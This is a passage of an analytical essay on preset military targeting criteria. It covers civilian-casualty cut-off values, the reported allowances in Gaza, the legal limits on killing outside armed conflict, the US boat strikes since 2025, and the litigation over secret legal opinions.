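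French doctrine treats an estimate of civilian deaths as an aid to the person who must weigh the risk against the military advantage (CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre). The 2015 US instruction also compares the estimate with a preset number.

### The cut-off value as a trigger

That number is the casualty cut-off value. Under the instruction, the president or the defence secretary sets it for each operation, usually in the rules of engagement, and a theatre commander may set one if neither has done so. With a cut-off of five, the estimate for the house in the example is too high only at night, so the analyst marks the target "Day attack only". If every estimate exceeds the cut-off, the target needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that power.

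On paper, the cut-off only determines when a strike needs higher approval, and a commander whose estimate falls below it must still decide whether the expected harm would be excessive. If staff treat the number as an allowance, nobody weighs the harm. An order that authorises an officer to risk up to 20 civilians can be read either way.

The instruction's wording makes it easy to confuse the two uses of the cut-off. One of its five basic questions is whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander needs to decide. The appendix on casualty estimates repeats that question but omits the part about excessive harm, and it calls the cut-off "the primary decision aid".

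The history of the number also suggests that it is an allowance. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told the trade paper Defense Daily that on the first night of the Afghan war in 2001, a drone crew had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said that with such a number, "the lawyers could be told to stand down", so on his account it was meant to replace a lawyer's review of the particular strike.

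The limit on expected civilian deaths per strike was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the limit was zero for most targets until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. Gersten said the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

A cut-off of zero works quite well as a trigger for review, since any expected casualty sends the decision up the chain of command. But the higher review may be thin. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties, and said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten tells this approvingly, as a sign of trust in a trained commander's judgement, but by his account, exceeding the cut-off did not bring a second opinion on the strike.

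The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using cut-off values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful, and that it had removed them from the next edition of the instruction, which is classified. The military still estimates civilian casualties, and an August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the casualty worksheet among its materials. Rules of engagement for particular operations are usually secret too, so outsiders cannot rule out that some still contain a cut-off value.

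Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought the cut-off forced officials to discuss, before a campaign began, how many casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said that lower cut-offs were associated with less civilian harm. The retired general David Deptula objected that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

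Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, made the more basic complaint that nobody compared the estimates with the actual deaths. He said planners in 2003 had used old Iraqi census figures. The Pentagon replied that isolating the effect of one estimating tool was generally not practical, but Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said it was both practical and necessary. Lewis and Garlasco have the better case, because a cut-off of five deaths means little if strikes estimated to kill five civilians often kill 15.

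An estimate can also be wrong by far more than that. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon attributed most of the destruction to explosives that Islamic State had placed there. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. No cut-off would have stopped the strike, because the estimate did not include those civilians.

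### The reported allowances in Gaza

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the Israeli military issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, in earlier wars with Hamas the air force could strike only when it expected no civilian casualties. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, citing the same investigation, reported that the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, and that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 at risk.

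Eight months earlier, +972's sources had given similar numbers. They said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant marked by its Lavender system, and that it had several times accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes one operator who said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

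The Israeli military told the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. In response to the Lavender reports, it said that it weighs the advantage against the expected harm for each target and does not strike when the harm would be excessive.

The order, as the Times describes it, does not settle the dispute, because an officer with authority to risk 20 civilian lives may still refuse to risk three. The military's reply describes the number being used this way. The strongest evidence that it was an allowance comes from anonymous officers. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which fits a loosened policy but does not show how many deaths planners expected.

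The estimates may also have been poor. According to +972's sources, software calculated how many people were in a house from its usual number of residents and the share of the neighbourhood that had left, so a house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as five. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the real number was more likely to be ten or none. If the army struck because the target had just come home, his family was probably there too, and the estimate of five would be well below the harm a reasonable commander should have expected.

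### Two strikes and one number

Suppose a force fighting group X allows up to 15 civilian deaths per strike. One evening it can bomb a flat where a junior fighter who guards a storeroom is asleep. Planners expect the bomb to kill 12 civilians in the building, which is within the limit, even though he will walk to work alone the next morning.

In another district, a rocket crew is minutes from firing at a camp where 300 of the force's soldiers are sleeping. Only one aircraft is close enough to stop the attack, and its bomb would probably kill 16 people in the workshop next to the crew.

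The allowance permits the first strike and forbids the second, but proportionality almost certainly requires the opposite. Killing one guard offers very little advantage compared with 12 civilian deaths, and the duty to limit civilian harm would oblige the force to wait until morning anyway. Stopping the rocket offers a large and immediate advantage, and a reasonable commander could conclude that 16 civilian deaths would not be excessive.

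No single allowance would forbid the first strike and permit the second, since the first requires a number below 12 and the second requires at least 16.

Using 15 expected civilian deaths as the trigger for referral solves only part of the problem. The rocket strike goes to a senior commander, who may approve it if the call gets through in time. The strike on the flat isn't referred, so the decision depends on whether the junior officer approving it understands that 12 deaths can be too many.

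### Pricing targets by type

The obvious fix is to set a separate number for each type of target. A force might allow no expected civilian deaths for a guard, five for a battalion commander and 30 for a launcher about to fire, which gives the right answer in both cases above. The US values already varied this way.

There is a serious argument for setting acceptable civilian deaths in advance. Much of a target's value comes from its type, since destroying one working tank usually weakens an enemy about as much as destroying another. Senior commanders know the campaign plan and can compare types calmly, while an officer on a night shift may overrate the target on the screen. A commander who approves a strike has in effect decided that the target was worth the expected deaths, and writing that value down at least exposes it to criticism.

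But a typical value is an average, so it hides differences between targets, just as the average precision of a target list does. A battalion commander whose men surrendered last week is worth much less than one who is preparing an assault. Values also fall during a campaign. Killing a guard may matter a little when group X has 500 men, but hardly at all when it has 30,000 and can replace him within a day.

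An allowance per strike also does not limit total deaths. Five hundred strikes, each allowed 20 civilian deaths, would permit 10,000 expected deaths, which is why the reported removal of Israel's daily limit matters. Anyone who justifies these deaths by the advantage of the whole campaign, such as defeating group X, also has to count the civilian harm of the whole campaign.

Dorsey objects to fixing the numbers at all. She argues that the law requires commanders to judge each case, and that a preset figure encourages them to approve a calculation without scrutiny. It can also anchor their judgement, so that a commander who starts from 15 deaths will find 12 moderate. She expects AI to make this worse by producing estimates faster than anyone can question them. Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar Dorsey cites, focuses on software that would recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Such software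 compares the case with patterns in its training data, whereas the law requires a judgement about the particular attack. Woodcock also argues that civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure, and that valuing human life is a moral judgement that software cannot make.

Civilian lives and military advantage have no common measure, but that alone does not rule out setting acceptable civilian deaths in advance, because commanders compare the two whenever they approve a strike that will kill civilians. The objection about context is stronger, since a table written beforehand cannot account for details such as a guard's walk to work. Anchoring is a practical danger, but a force could reduce it, for instance by requiring commanders to write down what a strike would achieve before they see the casualty estimate.

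Despite these objections, armed forces can still use numbers in several ways. Staff can estimate casualties, provided that they report the uncertainty and check past estimates against actual deaths. Commanders can use a cut-off to refer hard cases to a higher level, provided that the orders state that falling below it does not mean a strike is approved. A force may also set a ceiling that only prohibits strikes, for example by forbidding any attack on a junior fighter that is expected to kill civilians. Such a ceiling can be stricter than the law and may let some targets escape, as Deptula complained, but it cannot make an excessive attack lawful.

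A limit on civilian casualties set in advance comes close to settling whether a strike is proportionate only if the limit is zero. If planners reasonably expect no civilian to be hurt, they have no casualties to weigh, though they must still consider damage to homes and water pipes. With any higher limit, someone has to assess what the particular strike would achieve, because that determines whether even one expected death is excessive.

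## Criteria for killing outside armed conflict

Casualty limits, score thresholds and approved target types all make legal sense only in an armed conflict, because only the law of armed conflict lets a state kill people for belonging to the other side. Outside armed conflict, human-rights law governs. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, forbids states to take anyone's life "arbitrarily".

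### The person and the moment

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated in its General Comment 36 of 2018 that officials may kill someone intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The person must pose an immediate danger to someone's life, and milder measures must be insufficient to stop it.

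The committee applies the rule to people abroad whose lives a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States has long denied that the Covenant binds it outside its territory. But Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* notes that the US Army's legal handbook says the ban on arbitrary killing applies abroad.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test in McCann and Others v United Kingdom (1995). In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), Daniel McCann, Mairéad Farrell and Seán Savage. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had left a car bomb nearby and could set it off by pressing a button. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb, though police later found explosives for a bomb in another car in Spain.

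The soldiers' rules of engagement were sound. The soldiers could fire only if they reasonably believed that a person was about to endanger life and that there was no other way to prevent it. The court accepted that they had honestly believed this, and did not blame them. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. It found that the authorities could have stopped the three suspects at the border, had made too little allowance for mistakes in the intelligence, and had sent in soldiers trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. The dissenting judges thought the majority was relying on hindsight.

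The three really were IRA members planning an attack, and the court refused their families damages for that reason. Correct identification as members of a violent group had not made the killings lawful. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A killing is lawful only if the person threatens life at that moment and nothing milder will stop the threat.
2. Membership of a group lasts. A member is still a member while asleep, driving home or raising both hands.
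3. Proof of membership therefore never shows that a killing is lawful.

Membership of a group can still be evidence of a threat. If members have blown themselves up at checkpoints, a policeman has more reason to fear a known member who reaches under his coat. Criteria can also tell officers when to keep their distance, call for help or hold fire. The only criterion that could authorise a killing is one that repeats the whole legal test, such as "anyone about to detonate a bomb whom nothing else can stop", and an officer would still have to make that entire judgement on the spot.

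### The open-fire rules at the Gaza fence

In the spring of 2018, thousands of Palestinians demonstrated every week along the fence between Gaza and Israel. Some threw stones or tried to cut the fence, and Israeli soldiers fired live rounds into the crowds. Human-rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to strike down the classified open-fire rules, arguing that they let soldiers shoot people who were not endangering anyone's life.

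The state replied that the protests were part of its armed conflict with Hamas, but that soldiers could use live fire against a crowd only as a last resort against a real danger to life or limb. Marksmen could also aim at the legs of "main inciters" to remove the danger posed by the crowd.

On 24 May 2018, after more than 100 people had died, three judges unanimously dismissed the petitions. They accepted that the rules, as the state had described them, were lawful. They did not decide whether soldiers had obeyed the rules in any particular shooting, and left that to the army's own inquiries.

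A UN Human Rights Council commission of inquiry reported in February 2019 that Israeli forces had killed 183 people with live ammunition at the Gaza protests by the end of 2018. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the shooting was unlawful in all but two incidents, one of which may have involved direct participation in hostilities and the other an imminent threat to life. The commission lacked the soldiers' evidence because Israel did not cooperate, and Israel rejected the report as biased.

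The two findings are partly compatible, since soldiers can break a lawful rule. But the commission also criticised the rules. It recommended that Israel forbid its forces to target people solely for their affiliation to a group rather than for their conduct. The category of "main inciter" is based more on conduct than group membership is, but it raises the same difficulty. A man who urges others towards the fence may be making the crowd more dangerous, but shooting him is necessary only if the crowd is about to endanger life and wounding him would stop it. A marksman who knows only that the man is an inciter does not know whether either condition is met.

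Reviewing the rules was still worthwhile. If they had allowed soldiers to shoot anyone near the fence, the court could have stopped every later shooting under them. But some defects appear only when soldiers apply the rules. In July 2019 Israeli media quoted a senior officer as saying that marksmen were first ordered to aim at the legs, but because people kept dying of leg wounds, the orders were changed to below the knee and finally to the ankle.

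### The boat strikes

US forces have been killing people in small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since September 2025, mainly for their alleged links to drug-trafficking groups. The fullest account of the criteria is *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), written for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that wants the strikes stopped. Much of the account draws on press reports that cite unnamed officials.

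On 25 July 2025 President Trump signed a secret directive authorising force against 24 "designated terrorist organisations". On 5 August Hegseth set the targeting criteria in an execute order, the document that starts an operation. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the criteria used language from the campaign against al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

The first boat strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel signed its opinion justifying the strikes three days later, though the opinion reportedly set out conclusions that a small group of government lawyers had reached in July. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* reports that the opinion has a secret list of groups and an annex of intelligence findings about them. According to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies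 Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs*, the list includes the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, the Colombian guerrillas of the ELN and several groups linked to the Sinaloa Cartel.

The State Department has put many such groups on its public list of terrorist organisations. The former Justice Department lawyer Marty Lederman points out in Just Security's *The Many Ways in Which the September 2 Caribbean Strike was Unlawful* that listing a group allows sanctions but does not cover killing.

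By 30 September 2026 the military had carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to a Common Dreams report on a judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the secret opinion. By the end of November the strikes had killed at least 249 people, including 23 whom searchers never found, and destroyed 81 vessels, according to a CNN count in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026) reports 246 deaths.

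### What a strike required

The criteria are still secret, so outsiders know them only from people who have read them or heard officials describe them.

| When | Who | What they said about the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Representative Sara Jacobs, after a Pentagon briefing | Strikes need a connection to a listed group or an affiliate, and no positive identification of those aboard |
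| December 2025 | The Washington Post, on the execute order | "Reasonable certainty" that the adult males are members or affiliates |
| March 2026 | General Francis Donovan, head of US Southern Command | The vessel's observed activities, and whether those aboard are affiliated with a listed group |
| June 2026 | Senator Tim Kaine | Three criteria he could not disclose, none of which was evidence of drugs on the boat |
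| June 2026 | Senator Rand Paul | A strike does not require weapons or drugs aboard |

Most of these accounts rest on affiliation, which nobody has publicly defined. One official said the military classed only one of the 11 people killed in the first strike as a member of a listed group, and the other ten as affiliates. Jacobs said briefers described affiliates as up to "three hops" from a known member, meaning a contact of a contact of a contact.

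If each person has 40 contacts and none overlap, one member leads to 40 people at the first hop, 1,600 at the second and 64,000 at the third. Real contacts overlap heavily, especially in a small port, so three hops from one smuggler could include the whole town. Briefers may have required more than contact, but some people they briefed told The Intercept that little more than a conversation with a member might be enough.

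The Washington Post had reported that officials considered drugs on board, the route and intercepted calls when they assessed affiliation. That is consistent with Kaine's statement if drugs count as evidence but are not required for a strike. The Pentagon has never explained how it weighs them.

Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, the Coast Guard found no contraband on about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion of smuggling. If the strikes were no more accurate, about 14 of the first 70 hit boats without drugs. The comparison is rough because crews sometimes throw their cargo overboard, and the military may demand better intelligence before it fires than the Coast Guard does before a search. Mistakes are also harder to discover after a strike than after a search, which leaves the boat able to sail on, because the missile sinks most of the evidence.

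Targeting by criteria could easily lead to mistakes, because smugglers and fishermen on these coasts often use the same kind of boat, and the boats that carry drugs out sometimes bring passengers back. Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two men from the Trinidadian village of Las Cuevas, died in a strike in October 2025. According to their families' lawsuit, they were travelling home after months of work in Venezuela. When US forces killed six people on 30 November 2026, Southern Command described "a go-fast vessel operating along established narco-trafficking routes" and said intelligence had confirmed the vessel's involvement in trafficking. *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (The Rio Times, 2026) notes that the command named no group and published no evidence.

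A military official told The Intercept in late 2025 that the senior lawyer of Joint Special Operations Command, or a deputy, had been in the operations room for every boat strike. Hegseth has praised the officers there for making sure each boat is tied to a listed group. But an executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding throughout the executive branch. The lawyer could therefore ask whether a boat met the criteria, but could not formally reopen the question of whether the criteria were lawful. Southern Command's senior lawyer reportedly raised that question before the strikes began, and officials overruled him.

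### Whether there is an armed conflict

The administration has told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with the listed cartels, meaning a war between a state and an organised armed group. It says that their trafficking amounts to an armed attack, that the smugglers are "unlawful combatants" and that the strikes are self-defence. At the UN Security Council, the US delegate called the cartels armed, well organised and equipped with paramilitary capabilities. A Justice Department spokesperson told The Intercept that the strikes complied with the law of armed conflict and that the orders were lawful.

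Before recognising such a conflict, international courts look for a sufficiently organised armed group and protracted fighting between it and the state. Protracted fighting is plainly missing, because although cartels kill many people in Latin America, only US forces have been shooting at sea. For most groups on the list, sufficient organisation is also doubtful. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report for the American Society of International Law, cites a US intelligence assessment that Tren de Aragua works in loosely organised, decentralised cells. The ELN is a real guerrilla army, but it has been fighting Colombia.

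The administration's best argument is the scale of the harm, because drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, more than many wars do. The administration told Congress that it based its conclusion on the cumulative effects of the cartels' hostile acts. But the legal test is about fighting, and selling a deadly product is a different kind of crime. The argument is also weak for these boats, which mostly carry cocaine, while fentanyl, which causes most of the deaths, comes mainly overland from Mexico.

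The War Powers Resolution requires Congress to authorise "hostilities" that last more than 60 days. To avoid this requirement, officials also argue that the strikes are not hostilities because they put no US personnel in danger. This does not strictly contradict the claim of an armed conflict, since a statute and a treaty can use different definitions. But if nobody is shooting back, it is hard to see how the strikes amount to the protracted fighting that an armed conflict requires.

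Without an armed conflict, the strikes fail the test in General Comment 36, because nobody has shown that a crew was about to kill anyone and the strikes were not strictly necessary. The Coast Guard has long stopped such boats by firing warning shots and disabling their engines, and still does. Lederman notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the first strike that the military could have intercepted the boat, but the president chose to destroy it to "send a message". Mother Jones (2026) reported that on the first anniversary of that strike, the UN Human Rights Office said that no armed conflict existed and that the United States was killing people without any legal basis.

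### Whether the criteria would pass in a war

Even if the administration is right that there is an armed conflict, it would still have to show that the people aboard the boat were members of an enemy armed group or were taking a direct part in hostilities, or that something else on board was a military objective.

Few of the people killed could be targeted as members. By the official's account of the first strike, only one of the 11 could, and only if he belonged to an armed force fighting the United States, which Tren de Aragua is not known to have. "Affiliate" is not a category in the law of armed conflict. Someone three contacts away from a fighter is a civilian, and reasonable certainty about that link does not make the person a lawful target. In Wolf's terms, this is a mistake of legal qualification, which better intelligence would not correct.

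Direct participation in hostilities also fails to justify killing a man for carrying cocaine to unknown buyers. A member of the ICRC's expert group recalls in Just Security that the experts discussed a civilian driving a lorry of ammunition from a factory to a port. They agreed that the driver kept his protection from direct attack, although the lorry itself was a target. He would have lost that protection only if he had been delivering the ammunition to a firing position at the front. The man carrying cocaine is further from any fighting than the lorry driver.

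The Justice Department's opinion reportedly avoids both problems by treating the drugs as the target. On this theory, the cargo is a military objective because the cartels spend the proceeds on war, and any civilians aboard are collateral damage whose deaths can be justified under a proportionality assessment. The theory extends the American argument for bombing drug laboratories in Afghanistan, which most states reject even when the drugs fund an actual armed conflict.

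The reported criteria do not fit the government's theory that the cocaine is the military objective. Under that theory, an attacker has to verify that a boat is carrying cocaine. Kaine says that evidence of drugs was not one of the criteria. Officers may often have had such evidence anyway, but a rule that lets them strike without it allows attacks on boats that carry no military objective, even under the government's theory.

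The theory also makes the crews civilians, so their deaths count fully in the proportionality assessment. Rubio has said that cartels expect to lose about 2 per cent of their cargo and budget for it. If so, destroying a single cargo gains very little. He argued that blowing up the boats would deter traffickers, which seizing their cargo had not done. But seizure also deprives the cartel of its boat and drugs, so much of the extra deterrence must come from killing the crew. An attacker cannot count civilian deaths as the advantage that justifies them.

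The duty to limit civilian harm also counts against the strikes, because the Coast Guard's tested methods eliminate the revenue without killing the crew.

The second attack on 2 September would have been unlawful even against enemy fighters if the survivors were helpless, because the law of war protects the shipwrecked. Two men were clinging to the overturned hull, and people who have seen the video say they waved. About 45 minutes after the first strike, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered another after consulting his lawyer. He reportedly told members of Congress that the lawyer had considered it lawful. A US official said Bradley did not interpret the waving as a two-armed surrender, but the law protects shipwrecked people even if they have not surrendered.

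After later strikes, US forces rescued three survivors and released all of them. In The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, Jacobs said that briefers had said they lacked the evidence to hold or try survivors. Representative Adam Smith summed up what he had heard as "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them". Some of the evidence may have come from secret sources that officials did not want to expose in court. But a state can detain enemy fighters without a criminal trial while a war lasts, so if these men were combatants, the administration gave up a power that its own theory gives it. According to the New York Times, officials had orders to send survivors home or to a third country to avoid court cases that could force the government to show its evidence.

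## Secret criteria and what outsiders can check

By sending survivors home, officials avoided having to show a court their evidence about particular boats. They have also fought to keep the legal basis for the whole campaign secret, which matters more because outsiders can't identify a mistake in a targeting rule without knowing the rule. A reporter who visits a destroyed house may discover that a lawyer was wrong to approve striking it, but can see the results of only one strike at a time.

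Suppose a force has struck 70 boats under a secret rule, and 14 of them were carrying nothing illegal. If outsiders can establish who was aboard in one of every ten strikes, they will probably find only one or two of those 14. The force can call these isolated mistakes, and outsiders cannot show that the same rule produced all 14.

### The case for keeping criteria secret

The best argument for secrecy is that an enemy who knows the criteria can evade them. In the invented district, a man seen moving rockets had a 72 per cent chance of being a fighter. If group X learns of this signature and hides its loads, so that observers see only one fighter in 100 moving rockets instead of one in 20, the chance falls to about 34 per cent. A leak would therefore help fighters, and it would also endanger civilians unless the force noticed the change and dropped the signature.

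Publishing criteria can also expose informants or intercepted calls. In the lawsuit over the boat-strike opinion, the Justice Department (2026) argued that parts of the text contain classified facts and information about intelligence sources and methods. Governments add that lawyers give franker advice in private.

These arguments are much stronger for some parts of a criterion than for others. Group X gains nothing from reading that its command posts are lawful targets, but it would gain a lot from learning that software counts visits from its commanders' phones. Learning that the overall error rate was one in ten would not help it hide. So a government can usually publish the class of people it claims the right to attack while keeping secret the signs it uses to recognise them. The Trump administration published the legal opinion on its capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,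 almost immediately, as Just Security notes, while withholding the one on the boats.

### What lawsuits have brought out

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a US agency for its records and sue if it refuses. Agencies may withhold classified material and confidential legal advice, among other things.

Two New York Times reporters and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the Freedom of Information Act to seek the legal opinions behind the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki. They lost in the trial court in January 2013. A month later NBC published a leaked Justice Department summary of the legal argument, and the department then released it officially. In April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for the reporters in New York Times v Department of Justice. It held that the government could no longer keep the legal analysis secret after publishing the summary and repeatedly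 assuring the public that such killings were lawful.

The court released the opinion that June, without the intelligence about al-Awlaki. Readers could follow the argument that the government may kill a US citizen who is an operational leader of an enemy force if it cannot feasibly capture him, but they could not check whether al-Awlaki was such a leader. The opinion also dealt with one named man, so it did not explain how the CIA chose people whose names it didn't know.

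Later lawsuits came closer to the criteria themselves.

| Document | Written | Made public | What brought it out | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on al-Awlaki | July 2010 | June 2014 | Appeals court order | The evidence against him |
| Guidance on strikes outside war zones | May 2013 | August 2016 | ACLU lawsuit | Parts of the section on targets other than named people |
| Principles that replaced the guidance | 2017 | Spring 2021 | ACLU and New York Times lawsuits | The variations for particular countries |
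| Boat-strike opinion | September 2025 | Not released by early December 2026 | | The whole text |

The first three texts took three to four years to come out. By then al-Awlaki was dead and Biden had suspended the 2017 principles, so only the 2013 guidance was still in force when it was released. The lawsuits were also about documents, and American courts have generally avoided ruling on the strikes themselves. According to an essay in Just Security, secrecy and the executive's opposition to judicial review had hollowed out this area of law long before the boat strikes.

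### The boat-strike opinion

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the opinion on 15 October 2025 and sued in December. The Justice Department withheld all of it. Two of the privileges it claimed protect a lawyer's advice to a client and the discussions that lead up to a government decision, but neither covers "working law", a text that an agency applies as its law.

The Justice Department said the opinion was only advice to help the president decide. In July 2026 the plaintiffs pointed to acting attorney general Todd Blanche's Senate testimony about the opinion. The department answered that he had only been replying to a senator's question, and that legal advice was "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force.

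On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes", as quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). Officials had repeatedly told the public that the opinion alone set the campaign's legal limits. The opinion therefore lost both privileges.

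The third privilege, for presidential communications, protects confidential advice to the president. Judge Engelmayer accepted that it had covered the opinion when lawyers wrote it. The government can lose this privilege by sharing a document outside the president's circle of advisers for purposes other than informing his decisions. The Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, had sworn that only senior officials and military leaders who needed to know, or their lawyers, had seen the Pentagon's copy. Engelmayer replied that a commander's need to know the limits of his authority "does not make him a presidential adviser" (ABC News, *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes*, 2026).

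Engelmayer ordered the government to give him the opinion for private review by 14 October, along with a sworn list of everyone who had had access to it. The list had to include their names and titles, and the dates and purposes of access.

A legal rule can govern strikes only if the people who carry them out know it, but the more widely the government circulates the legal opinion, the less it looks like private advice to the president. The government could tell commanders only the conclusions, and Engelmayer noted that a commander could rigorously follow the opinion without having seen it. But commanders would then apply a rule without knowing the reasons for it, which would make it harder for them to recognise a case that the rule should not cover.

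On 8 October the government asked Engelmayer to reconsider his demand for the list. He suspended the demand the same day, and the deadline passed without the list, though the government did hand over the opinion. The government argued that circulating the opinion within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that requiring it to submit the list would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, called both arguments "baseless", noting that if the government's account was true, it could win by submitting information it said was readily available. ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe que justifica* (2026) reports that he gave the government another 14 days.

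The docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* shows that the government filed a new brief on 10 November, along with a second declaration from Ryan Watzel, a career lawyer in the office that wrote the opinion. Engelmayer issued an order about the declaration a week later, and the government replied the next day. At the start of December, Engelmayer was still weighing the presidential privilege. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* explains that courts treat this privilege as harder to overcome than the other two.

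Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not reveal the conditions for firing on a particular boat. Those are in Hegseth's execute order, which is separate from the opinion. The opinion reportedly contains a list of groups and the theory that the drugs are the target. A lawsuit by the families of two men killed in October 2025 could in principle force the government to explain why the men's boat qualified, unless the government successfully claims secrecy there too.

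### The Ramstein judgment

Foreign courts can become involved when their own country helps carry out the strikes. Signals between American drone pilots and aircraft over Yemen pass through a relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. In August 2012 a US strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family, a policeman and a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda. Relatives sued the German government to make it act against this use of the base. An appeals court in Münster partly agreed with them in 2019, but Germany's highest administrative court overturned that ruling in 2020.

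On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint. It accepted that the German constitution can require the state to protect people abroad from another state's attacks, on two conditions. The attacks must have a sufficient connection to German state authority, and there must be a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating the international law that protects life.

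The complaint failed on the second condition. The United States defines a fighter more broadly than the ICRC does, but the court held that Germany need not intervene merely because it might draw the line elsewhere. The court asked whether the American criteria were untenable and did not find that they were.

A test for systematic violations of the law suits criteria-level approval well, because applying an unlawful criterion is about the clearest way to break the law systematically. But people who sue need to show what the criterion is, and the Yemeni relatives' evidence was mainly published American statements and the results of separate strikes. A state could pass the test by publishing a defensible definition of a fighter and secretly applying a looser one.

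The test still has some force, because "affiliate", in the sense reported for the boat strikes, would be much harder to defend as a tenable view of who may be attacked. Allies can also act without a court. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats with the United States because it thought the strikes illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

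### What can be inferred from strikes

Casualty totals are the easiest evidence for outsiders to obtain, but they are among the least informative about targeting criteria. In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated that 380 to 801 civilians had died over the same period. The government's figure may be lower because it had better intelligence about the dead or because it counted more people as combatants. The totals can't settle which, because they don't show how officials classified each person killed.

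Repeated mistakes of the same kind reveal more about the criteria than a single mistake does. Suppose reporters document eight wrongful strikes in a province, and six of them hit men loading fertiliser. Few people in the province load fertiliser, so the force probably treats something about that work as a sign of bomb-making. Reporters would still need to check whether they heard about these cases only because the farms were near a road. Gotovina's acquittal on appeal shows that an inference from a pattern of impacts can fail.

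Leaks can reveal the wording of a rule, which examining craters cannot. They usually come from people who object to what they saw and who saw one stage of the process, as the Israeli military says of the soldiers in *NAZA*. Members of Congress who describe secret briefings have to leave things out, as Kaine did with the three boat-strike criteria.

Outsiders can almost never calculate an error rate. They may count the strikes that went wrong, but they also need to know how many went right, and few people visit the sites of successful strikes. Outsiders find it nearly as hard to tell whether the rule, the data or the person applying the rule was at fault. At Minab, they could see that missiles had hit a school, but they learned about the outdated label only from unnamed officials.

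### Review without publication

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US departments, can read classified orders and publish findings without printing the orders. The Pentagon's inspector general did so in the May 2026 report on the department's cuts to civilian-harm staff and data. The loss of funding for the data platform is a serious problem for anyone testing criteria, because a reviewer needs records that connect each strike to the rule officers approved it under and to anything investigators later learned about the dead. Without those records, twenty wrongful strikes under one bad rule look unrelated to the reviewer, as they do to the public.

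An inspector general's independence also has limits. By law, the defence secretary may stop an inquiry for national security reasons, though Congress must be told. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

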